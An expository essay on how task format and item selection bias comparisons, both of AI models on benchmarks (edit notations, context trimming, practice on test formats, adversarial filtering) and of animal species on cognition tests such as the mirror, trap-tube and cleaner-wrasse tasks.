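Hashline did worse on Python for all three models and made little consistent difference elsewhere. Each task is worth 5 points, so most of these differences amount to one or two tasks. nwyin suggests that Hashline did worse on Python because indentation is part of a Python program's meaning. The results may also conflict because Bölük's harness reported programming errors to the model, which could then try again.

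nwyin concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the edit notation. That holds for replace and hashline in this small test, but nwyin left out patch, which produced the largest effect in Bölük's. The two results are compatible if most current models can handle either of the simpler notations and many can't handle OpenAI's.

### When the history no longer fits

Coding agents have the same memory problem as models playing ARC-AGI-3, because program files and error messages quickly fill the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one harness with the same model. The control sends the model the whole conversation in order. The alternative shortens the results of older tool calls as the context window fills, and intervenes when the model repeats itself or stalls.

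The main comparison used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model could see only 20,480 tokens at a time and had eight minutes per attempt. The number of tasks solved completely rose from 43 (25%) to 72 (43%). Partial progress also increased. On average, 49% of the tests that the bug had caused to fail passed after the repair, up from 28%.

Three other models also improved in the new configuration, even though it wasn't adjusted for them, so it's unlikely that the researchers had just found a quirk of one model. The improvements alone aren't evidence for or against bias, which would depend on whether some models gained more than others.

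The size of the gain depends heavily on the small context window. When the researchers gave Qwen3.6 a much larger window, the two configurations produced similar results on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. On FeatureBench, the alternative still scored higher on partial progress. How the harness trims the history may therefore matter little for coding tasks that fit comfortably in a model's window, but it can matter again for longer tasks.

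## Practice with the format and items chosen against particular models

Even when two models receive the same prompt in the same harness, one may have an advantage that predates the test. It may have been trained on that type of question, or the benchmark's developers may have kept only questions that the other model got wrong.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term *training on the test task* for any training that draws on knowledge of the tests. A developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that targets benchmarks directly. A classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions,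 so that a model can train on only the top-scoring tenth of the text.

Practising a test's format is different from seeing its answers in advance. Checks for leaked questions look for copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A model can pass such a check after practising on thousands of new questions in the test's exact format.

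To measure the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models without training as chat assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. Newer models often use more computation in training, so the researchers fitted a formula that takes this into account:

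A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the school arithmetic test GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematical examples. The newer models' lead fell to about zero on both tests, although the GSM8K estimate is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The same extra training had mixed results on five harder benchmarks:

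| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead that remained |
|---|---|
| GPQA, MuSR | Almost none |
| BBH | 60% (could be chance) |
| MATH, hardest problems | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro | 81% |

The practice questions may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6, which could be chance.

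The best evidence that format was responsible for newer models' lead on MMLU comes from changing the format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead in the completion format, where the prompt doesn't list the options. When the same questions came with lettered options, they led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared without the letters. This suggests the newer models were better at lettered questions but didn't necessarily know more. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats.

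The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples presumably teach mathematics as well as the format. The older models may therefore have caught up by getting better at mathematics. This is less of a concern with the practice questions for MMLU, which mostly test reading comprehension and could hardly have taught the facts needed to answer MMLU questions.

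Giving all the models equal training moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places. A test of 36 chat models gave similar results, with a smaller initial gap. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Since then, most developers have probably given their models plenty of practice with questions that have lettered answers, so this bias may now be larger for unusual formats than for common ones.

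### Learning the format in 20 steps

If a model's score rises after practice, it may have learned the format, the subject or both. In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these gains. They used language models to write 56,000 multiple-choice questions based on papers in *Nature Communications*, and trained small Qwen models by rewarding them for choosing the right option. The smallest model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 31.5% to 42.5%. A search for shared word sequences found no overlap between the new questions and MMLU-Pro, so the gain came from practice rather than from leaked test questions.

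After five training steps, software could extract an answer from 89% of the model's replies to MMLU-Pro questions. The share rose to about 95% by step 20 and then levelled off. Accuracy kept rising, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the later gains came from better reasoning.

The later gains can't come from more readable answers, but they may still come from practice with the format, because a model can also learn to rule out options or use shortcuts in their wording. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was still adapting to multiple choice during the first 100 steps, when its accuracy rose sharply. Learning to give readable answers took a fifth as long.

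The results by subject are more convincing. After the early jump, accuracy kept rising steadily in chemistry, physics and engineering, which the training questions cover well, but more slowly and less evenly in law, history and philosophy, which they cover less. Exam technique should help about as much in law as in chemistry, so some of the gain was probably in scientific ability.

Another comparison suggests that models learn specific features of a format. The researchers wrote the questions with four options, then expanded them to ten. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, training on the ten-option version raised the score by 11.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the four-option version. On GPQA, which has four options, the ten-option version raised it by 5.0 points and the four-option version by 4.0. This fits the finding that four-option practice did little to close the gap on MMLU-Pro. But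 the ten-option questions were also reworded and harder, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

### Keeping the questions a model got wrong

Many benchmark authors make a test harder by discarding questions that existing models can answer. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate questions, and models A and B each get 600 right:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 440 | 160 | 600 |
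| A wrong | 160 | 240 | 400 |

If the authors keep only the 400 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 160/400 = 40%, even though they scored the same on the full set. If the authors filter with B instead, the scores are reversed. In practice, A would score somewhat above zero when retested, because models' answers vary from run to run.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial filtering with 18 language models on four datasets. Their method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

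The filter made the tests harder. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model.

It also put the filtering model at a disadvantage. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the researchers used it as the filter for its own test, and none rose. The researchers trained separate copies of each model for filtering and for testing, so bad luck in a single run can't explain this. Models built from the same base apparently tend to get the same items wrong.

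Even apart from these cases, the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Some of this is probably noise, since strong filters left all the MNLI scores within about 10 points of each other, where a few questions can move a model several places. More seriously, stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so the comparison may depend on the least reliable questions.

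The models in that study are old and small by current standards, but benchmark authors still use this kind of selection. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one example, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check. Human experts then reviewed and refined them, and the organisers kept some of the final questions private to detect models overfitted to the public ones.

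The paper reports scores from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1 among models available before the release, and acknowledges that low scores are "partially by design". The questions are also hard for models released too late to have been used in the filter. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, although GPT-5 reached 25.3%. By February 12, 2026, the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

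The filter pushed the starting point towards zero, so some of the early rise in scores may simply reflect the arrival of models that weren't used to choose the questions. According to the paper, small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Selection can also favor the models used for filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Similarly, keeping only the 600 questions that model A got right would give A 100% and model B 440/600 = 73%. To check for bias, the researchers compared the five families with three models not used in the filter. Two of the families had elevated scores, which the researchers attribute to strong safety training. That is plausible, but three outside models are too few to rule out an effect of the filter.

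### Giving every model the same practice

Equal practice can make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first training each model on the benchmark's own practice questions. This training raised the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.52 to 0.76.

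The method takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to train their models and only 400 to test them. The 2026 study required 1,464 trained models and excluded models with more than 14 billion parameters. Evaluators also need a suitable set of practice questions and permission to train the model, which rules out many commercial models.

The choice of practice questions can introduce a new bias. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

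Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times without the answer key, and the training rewards it for giving its own most common answer. In a test on GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, compared with 32 times for ordinary training. The first step can be essential, since a model that skipped it on a medical benchmark ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies.

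Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had further trained for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

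The result is inconclusive because Wang and Heckel's practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, which other researchers had also used to make several of the improved versions. If such training improves reasoning, the original model would have caught up in the same way. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, where the most common answer is a poor indicator of the right one, and they haven't tried it on agents.

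Testing models after equal practice measures how good a model could become with training, which is useful to a company that plans to train it further. A company that will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score, preferably on questions in the format its customers use.

### Mixed panels and new questions

To reduce selection bias, benchmark authors can filter with a varied panel of models. In the example above, filtering with both A and B leaves 240 questions, and both models score 0% on them. But a third model that is equally good, and overlaps with each of them to the same degree, might get 60 of the 240 right and score 25%. A panel therefore makes comparisons fairer among the models in it, but not between those models and others. Phang and colleagues note that using a panel would also take much more computation and would still select too many disputed questions.

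Another option is to filter items only with models that won't be tested. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used capable but slightly smaller models for this reason. This avoids the most direct form of the problem, but a tested model built on the same base as a filter model may share its blind spots.

Authors can also write new questions without using models to filter them. Many of these will be too easy to separate the best models, so the test needs more questions. Expert questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per public question, and relied on nearly 1,000 contributors.

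New questions protect against leaked answers but not against the effects of practice. MuSR was a recent benchmark when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it, and access to GPQA's questions is restricted, yet newer models led on both until all the models had the same practice. Changing the format can take less work than writing new questions, and removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead without extra training. However, the completion format suits MMLU badly, so scores in that format may understate what all the models know.

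## Tasks that misjudged animals

Psychologists who compare animal species faced biased task formats long before AI evaluators did. A task designed around one species' senses, body or habits can make another species look less capable than it is. In several well-known cases, researchers changed the feature they suspected was causing the poor results, and the animals did better. Critics have disputed some of the new results, sometimes because the change also altered what the task measured.

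### The mirror test and a dog's nose

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup secretly marked chimpanzees' brows with an odourless red dye and watched them in front of a mirror. An animal passes this test if it uses the mirror to examine the mark, which many researchers take as evidence that it recognises itself. Horowitz writes in *Smelling themselves* that chimpanzees and bonobos reliably pass, and that children begin to pass between 18 months and two years. Researchers have also reported passes by dolphins, an elephant and a magpie, but not by dogs.

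The mirror test requires an animal to rely on its eyes and to care about a spot on its face. Dogs rely mainly on smell, and they groom themselves less than apes do. Dogs can use a mirror to find food behind them, so mirrors don't simply confuse them.

Horowitz therefore replaced the reflection with the dog's own urine and the dye with an added smell. Each dog had 30 seconds to sniff the canisters, and Horowitz measured how long it spent on each. In the first experiment, 36 dogs sniffed their own urine longer when it had the added smell. But that smell came from diseased tissue, and the dogs sniffed the tissue alone for about as long, so they may only have been interested in the tissue. Horowitz then tested 12 more dogs with anise oil, and they sniffed the mixture of their own urine and anise longer than either one alone.

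Gallup and James Anderson rejected the conclusion that dogs recognise themselves. Cazzolla Gatti quotes their two main objections in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*. First, dogs might react the same way to a change in any familiar smell, such as their owner's, and Horowitz didn't test this. Second, a dog that recognised its own altered smell should have sniffed its own body, as a chimpanzee touches its own brow, but Horowitz didn't report this.

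The first objection seems stronger, and Horowitz also suggests testing a marked sample from another dog in the household. Until someone runs that test, the results show that dogs can tell their usual smell from an altered version, which may require only familiarity. Cazzolla Gatti had earlier tested four dogs and reports that they sometimes sniffed themselves, but the dogs were loose together at the time, so this is hard to interpret. Cazzolla Gatti also claims to have invented the smell test and so has a stake in the dispute.

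The mark can be a problem too. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) points out that nearly all mirror studies have used marks that mean nothing to the animal, which may therefore ignore them. Even a meaningful mark doesn't always help. Marmosets marked with chocolate cream tried to eat it off the reflection.

### Hands and trunks

Gibbons were once thought to be worse than other apes at problems such as pulling in food with a string. In the 1960s, the primatologist Benjamin Beck noticed that the strings lay flat on a surface. Gibbons have long, hook-like hands that help them swing from branches but make it hard to pick up thin objects from the ground. When Beck raised the strings, the gibbons could grasp them and solved the problem.

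In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) placed fruit beyond the bars of an enclosure and gave three elephants bamboo sticks. None used a stick to reach the fruit, although they did use sticks to scratch themselves and pry at doors. The researchers suggest that holding a stick interferes with how an elephant finds food. The tip of the trunk smells and feels as well as grasps, and it curls back and may close when it holds a stick.

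The researchers then hung the fruit overhead and provided something to stand on. In the seventh session, Kandula, a seven-year-old male, rolled a plastic cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and reached the food. In the next session he used the cube nine times to reach food or other objects. He later fetched it from places where he couldn't see it at first, and used a tractor tyre or a large ball when the cube was missing.

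The two females, however, never moved the metal tub they were given for the same purpose, even though they had 28 sessions and had already learned to push large objects. The sticks therefore can't fully explain the elephants' failures. The second task also differed from the first in more than the tool, and Kandula already knew the cube as a toy. His success shows that at least one elephant can solve such a problem, but for these reasons it is weaker evidence for the researchers' theory about trunks.

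Researchers also disagree about what to call his success. Foerder and colleagues call it insight because it appeared suddenly and without visible trial and error. They acknowledge that some researchers would drop the word from studies of behaviour, since it implies an explanation that nobody has observed.

### Tools and moving containers

Psychologists test whether animals understand cause and effect with the trap-tube task, in which an animal has to use a stick to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall through a hole. In several studies, only one or two chimpanzees learned to solve it, according to Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*. But handling the stick is an auxiliary demand. Mulcahy and Call point out another in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*. The earlier tubes only let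 apes push the food away from themselves, which is particularly difficult for primates in some problems.

Seed and colleagues built a version of the trap problem that chimpanzees could solve without a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. The researchers then gave 15 chimpanzees a new task, about half with a tool and the rest without. Both the presence of a tool and experience with the earlier version significantly affected performance. This is better evidence than the elephant study because it compares the same problem with and without the suspected feature. Girndt, Meier and Call tested 37 apes and likewise concluded, in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, that features of the task had hidden the apes' ability.

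It is less clear what the chimpanzees had learned. Seed and colleagues believe the chimpanzees understood something about how the trap worked. But only one of the eight could transfer the solution to two tasks that shared no visual cue, so the others may have learned a rule about that particular box. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, warn that changing a trap task can make the problem conceptually simpler as well as remove obstacles. The great apes they tested solved two equivalent trap tasks but showed no sign of transferring what they learned from one to the other. Povinelli and Henley (2020) question the contrast between causal reasoning and learned association that many studies draw, including the one by Seed and colleagues.

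A moving container caused a similar problem in tests of whether dogs have *object permanence*, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. In the hard version, called invisible displacement, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that understands what happened should look behind the screen. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that dogs often failed, and that early studies concluded they couldn't track hidden objects.

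*The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs* (Müller, Riemer and colleagues, 2014) found that using a container made dogs do worse even in visible displacement tasks, where they can see the reward go to its hiding place. Dogs apparently follow the container instead of the reward. Failure in the harder, invisible displacement tasks therefore doesn't show that a dog has forgotten the reward or thinks it has ceased to exist.

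Zentall and Pattison (2016) argue in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* that dogs understand invisible displacement and can remember a hidden object's location for a considerable time. They also found evidence of object permanence by testing whether dogs react to events that should be impossible, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on search tasks. Sceptics have attributed dogs' earlier successes to visual cues such as the container's final position. The container's placement could therefore lead experimenters to underestimate dogs' ability in one experiment and overestimate it in another.

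### Begging and competing

In 1996, the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy tested whether six young chimpanzees understood that other individuals can see. The chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The other might have a bucket over her head. The chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned, but in most other cases they begged from either. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that the chimpanzees didn't understand seeing as a source of knowledge.

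One suspected problem was the motive, since chimpanzees often compete for food but have less reason to expect a helpful stranger to hand it over. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant animal. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, as if they knew what their rival could see.

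The change of motive may not be the only reason for the different result, because the new task also replaced people with other chimpanzees, and begging with walking to the food. According to *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017), the original comparison with 47 children also had problems. The experimenters couldn't teach the children to point, so the children chose a person by putting their hands on a handprint, while the chimpanzees had to gesture through a hole in a plastic barrier.

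Povinelli and colleagues have argued that an animal can behave the same way with or without an idea of what others see or know. For example, a subordinate animal might simply have learned to avoid food that a dominant one is facing. Povinelli and Eddy likewise treated the chimpanzees' improvement during their experiment as a sign of learning rather than understanding.

Leavens and colleagues reply that learning and understanding aren't alternatives, since an animal can come to understand something through experience. This seems right. But they also argue that no behaviour can prove or disprove an unobservable mental cause. If so, neither the begging experiment nor the competition experiment can show whether chimpanzees know what others see.

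### Upbringing

Leavens and colleagues examined nine studies that reported that children have better social understanding than apes. In all nine, only the apes were in cages. Most of the apes had grown up in institutions, with little experience of people pointing things out or giving and taking objects, while the children had experienced this every day at home. In eight of the studies, the apes' and children's ages didn't overlap; one compared 12-month-old infants with apes whose average age was 19 years.

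In one of these studies, 48 children did better on average than eight apes at using a person's pointing gesture to find something hidden. But two of the apes had grown up among people, and when Leavens compared only those two with the children, they did about equally well. Two animals is a very small sample, but *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* (Clark and Leavens, 2019) describes a study that provides somewhat better evidence. It compared 20 chimpanzees and bonobos matched for age and sex, half of them raised by people. Those raised by people were significantly better at following human directions.

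Upbringing also affects performance on tests that don't involve human gestures. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) describes adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. They did worse than mother-raised chimpanzees at adjusting when a rule was reversed, although both groups had lived in the same facility for the previous six years.

An animal's familiarity with the equipment can also affect its performance. *Comparing the Performances of Apes* describes a task in which apes can get a peanut out of a tube by adding water until it floats within reach. None of the chimpanzees in Leipzig solved it, while nine of 24 at the Ngamba sanctuary added water and five of those got the peanut. When the researchers gave the Leipzig chimpanzees a new water dispenser, the difference between the groups disappeared. The Leipzig chimpanzees may have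 been so used to drinking from the old dispenser that they didn't think of using its water for anything else.

To test the effect of cages, Clark and Leavens had pet dogs choose the cup that a person was pointing at, either from inside a child's playpen or with no barrier. In the first study, 31 dogs did about equally well in both conditions. In the second, which used a harder gesture and a separate group of dogs for each condition, the paper reports 67% correct without the barrier and 48% with it. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper's table of individual dogs shows the opposite pattern, with 58% correct without the barrier and 64% with it. The more consistent result is that dogs in the playpen more often chose neither cup. The scoring counted this as wrong, much as a parser does with an answer it can't interpret.

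Because of these problems, the nine studies can't separate the effects of species from those of experience. This doesn't show that apes and children have the same abilities, and Leavens and colleagues accept that a sound study might find a difference. Raising an ape among people may also give it abilities it wouldn't otherwise have, just as training an AI model before a benchmark can.

### A task made for a fish

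A task can also favor an unexpected species. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, their "clients". Some clients live nearby and have to wait, while visitors leave for another cleaner if they aren't served immediately. An adult cleaner therefore gets more food by serving visitors first.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this choice into an experiment. Each animal saw two plates with the same food, one permanent and one temporary. If it ate from the permanent plate first, the experimenter took the temporary one away, so it could eat from both only by starting with the temporary plate. After an animal learned this, the researchers swapped the roles of the plates. The primates that didn't learn within 100 trials got modified versions of the task.

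| | Learned within 100 trials | Learned a modified version | Relearned after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 of 6 | – | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 1 of 7 | – | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The adult fish needed a median of only 45 trials to learn the first version. The other animals may have struggled partly because both plates gave the same immediate reward, so the advantage of the right choice came only afterwards. The researchers suggest that the adult fish already had a rule of feeding first from whatever might leave. The fish may also have treated a disappearing plate as a lost client, since they responded to its return with the touches they use to reconcile with clients. Juveniles did poorly, which suggests that experience matters, as young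 cleaners have far fewer visiting clients, but maturation could also explain the difference.

In one modified version of the task, the researchers put a barrier between the capuchins' plates, made the plates easier to tell apart and shortened the wait between trials from 15 minutes to 5. After the swap, seven of the eight monkeys did about as well as the fish. Several features changed at once, and the monkeys had also completed at least 100 more trials by then, so we can't tell which change helped most.

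The orang-utans' improvement is less convincing. The researchers refilled the temporary plate when an orang-utan chose it first, so the right choice now brought more food immediately. This seems to remove the main difficulty of the original task. The apes' poor results after the swap may also understate their ability. Apes usually do well when a rule is reversed, but these apes found the procedure frustrating and often hit the trays or refused to take part.

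Salwiczek and colleagues doubt that procedural details explain the fish's success, since they adjusted the procedure for the primates and not for the fish. But the adult fish had grown up in the wild, while all the primates were born in captivity and rarely had to catch food that could escape. Like the comparisons of apes and children, the study therefore can't separate the effects of species and upbringing. The researchers propose testing adult cleaner fish that have been kept in captivity and haven't had to choose between visitors and residents. This would show how much of the fish's advantage comes from practice.

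## How comparative cognition separates ability from task

The corrected tasks in the previous section depended on someone guessing what was holding the animals back, such as a string lying flat on a surface. Comparative psychologists have also developed general methods for telling whether an animal lacks an ability or the task is unsuitable. They use these methods to check for hidden obstacles that could explain a failure, or shortcuts that could explain a success.

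### Varying the conditions

Rats that learn a maze for bran mash and are then switched to sunflower seeds make more wrong turns than rats given seeds all along. They seem to be reacting to a worse reward than they expected. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, contrasts them with goldfish that struck a target for 40 worms and carried on as before when the reward fell to four. Goldfish may not anticipate rewards, or these fish may just have been less hungry than the rats or cared less about the change.

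Researchers can't solve this by testing both species under equal conditions, because nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how to compare the value of a food pellet to the rat with the value of a worm to the fish. Keeping both without food for a day would not make them equally hungry.

Bitterman's alternative is *systematic variation*, testing a species under a range of conditions to see whether its result changes. For example, rats rewarded on only some trials usually keep trying longer after the rewards stop than rats rewarded on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite. To test whether hunger was responsible, researchers kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. The result was the same at both levels, so hunger is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can vary the reward, the stimuli and the required response in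 the same way.

If the animal succeeds under one of the new conditions, the researchers have found the obstacle. If it keeps failing, they can only say that none of the conditions they tried was enough. They can rarely try every condition, because the variables can interact and so must be tested in combination. Five variables with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Bitterman accepts that researchers will test only a sample, which may miss the combination that matters.

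One species' failure is also stronger evidence of a difference between species if the other succeeds under many conditions. For example, extra practice at telling two stimuli apart sometimes helps rats when the right and wrong choices are later swapped. But more often than not it doesn't help them, so its failure to help fish in two experiments is weak evidence that fish and rats differ.

Bitterman also rejects comparing each species' best score under any condition. If a score depends on both eyesight and learning ability, species A may have the higher best score because it sees better, even though species B learns better.

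### Macphail's null hypothesis

*The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) took this caution much further. Macphail used Bitterman's term *contextual variables* for factors such as hunger, reward, and sensory and motor demands. He had reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found no difference between nonhuman species that was clearly due to intelligence rather than to these variables. The paper therefore proposes the null hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. It attributes humans' greater intelligence to their capacity for language.

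The history of the field gave Macphail some support. In 1981, researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal collects food from several arms and has to remember which ones it has emptied. Macphail suspected a contextual variable. In 1985, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study. The contrast between rats and goldfish also became less clear. Bitterman had suggested that fish can't associate one stimulus with another, but later found that goldfish can. Rats don't always react to a worse reward. In a runway, for example, they don't slow down in this way when a strong sugar solution becomes a weak one.

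Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that most of the published replies to Macphail were negative. A central problem is that the hypothesis is very hard to refute. A defender can attribute any failure to an untested variable, and Macphail had conceded in 1985 that "there is no finite catalogue" of them. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but accepts that it may be impossible to disprove. Macphail did say that a series of failures by one species under systematic variation would count against it, but the paper doesn't specify how long the series must be.

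The null hypothesis is more convincing as a rule about evidence than as a claim about animals. It is sensible not to infer a lack of ability from an unexplained failure, but an experiment that can't detect a difference can't show that the abilities are equal.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, offer a more specific argument against the idea that contextual variables cause the differences between species. If they did, distantly related species should differ most, because a single task is less likely to suit both. But great apes, parrots and the crow family are only distantly related, and all three can track a hidden object in a moving container, while some of their closer relatives seem unable to. This makes unsuitable tasks less plausible as a single general explanation. However, the argument still relies on failures by many other species,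 and each could have failed because of a different obstacle.

### Patterns across tasks

A single score combines the ability with everything else the task requires, but a pattern of scores can sometimes separate them. Bastos and Taylor describe a comparison of crow-family species that store food with others that don't. The two groups did about equally well on a colour task, but the food-storing species did better on a location task. If the others had been less hungry or less attentive, they should have done worse on both. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020) cites a similar pattern as evidence against Macphail. Nonhuman primates learn to sort images faster when they can attend to a single feature, but pigeons don't.

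The psychologist Alan Kamil proposed testing several species on several very different tasks. If one species does better on all of them, the same detail of procedure is unlikely to have favoured it every time. *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog* (Kamil, Balda and Olson, 1994) applied this method to Clark's nutcrackers, pinyon jays, scrub jays and Mexican jays. Nutcrackers store tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and depend on them through the winter, while scrub jays store less food and depend on it much less. In earlier studies, nutcrackers had done better than scrub jays both at finding food they had stored and at a location task in a test chamber.

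The new task used a room with holes in the floor. A bird ate the food from four open holes, left for five minutes, and returned to find those four plus four new ones. Only the new holes contained food, so a bird that chose at random would get 50% right. With six birds per species, nutcrackers learned significantly faster than scrub jays and Mexican jays and ended up more accurate. The nutcrackers had no practice in the laboratory, while half the scrub jays had already taken part in experiments, so practice can't explain the nutcrackers' advantage.

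The nutcrackers' lead over scrub jays on three different tasks is much better evidence than a lead on one. But all the birds grew up in the wild, where nutcrackers presumably get far more practice at remembering locations. If this practice helps with every task, using more tasks can't separate its effect from that of an inherited ability.

The pattern also didn't hold in every test. When the researchers varied the delay at random between five minutes and five hours, the species differed only at the shorter delays. *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory task* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) found that scrub jays did better than nutcrackers in a different radial maze. That task also included locations that stayed the same from trial to trial, which may have changed what the birds needed to remember.

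Two tests with the same label may also measure different things. Troisi, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for cross-contextual consistency in spatial cognition or behavioral flexibility*, gave great tits two tests of spatial cognition and two of behavioural flexibility. Within each pair, an individual's score on one test did not predict its score on the other. Researchers therefore can't assume that two tests measure the same ability just because both involve locations. The result doesn't rule out differences between species, which may be larger than those between individuals.

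### One task for 36 species

In 2014, MacLean and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the same two tests of self-control to 36 species. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in one place and then saw the experimenter move it to another. It had to go to the new place instead of the old one. In the other, the animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder and then had to get it from a transparent one without reaching straight for the visible food.

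Using the same procedure for every species prevents researchers from making the test easier for their favourites, but it can require different things of different animals. In the first test, an animal has to follow a human hand, which is probably easier for an ape than for a bird. New Caledonian crows did poorly at first. Researchers then trained them to watch a hand put food in a container while also moving other cups and lids, and afterwards the crows did about as well as great apes, according to Bastos and Taylor. The training gave them no obvious practice in self-control, so they had probably failed earlier because they had trouble following the hand.

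The cylinder test may have a similar problem. An animal that has never encountered transparent plastic may not realise that anything stands between it and the food. Bumping into the cylinder would then show unfamiliarity with the material, not necessarily a lack of self-control. Researchers could check for this by giving some animals time with other transparent objects before the test.

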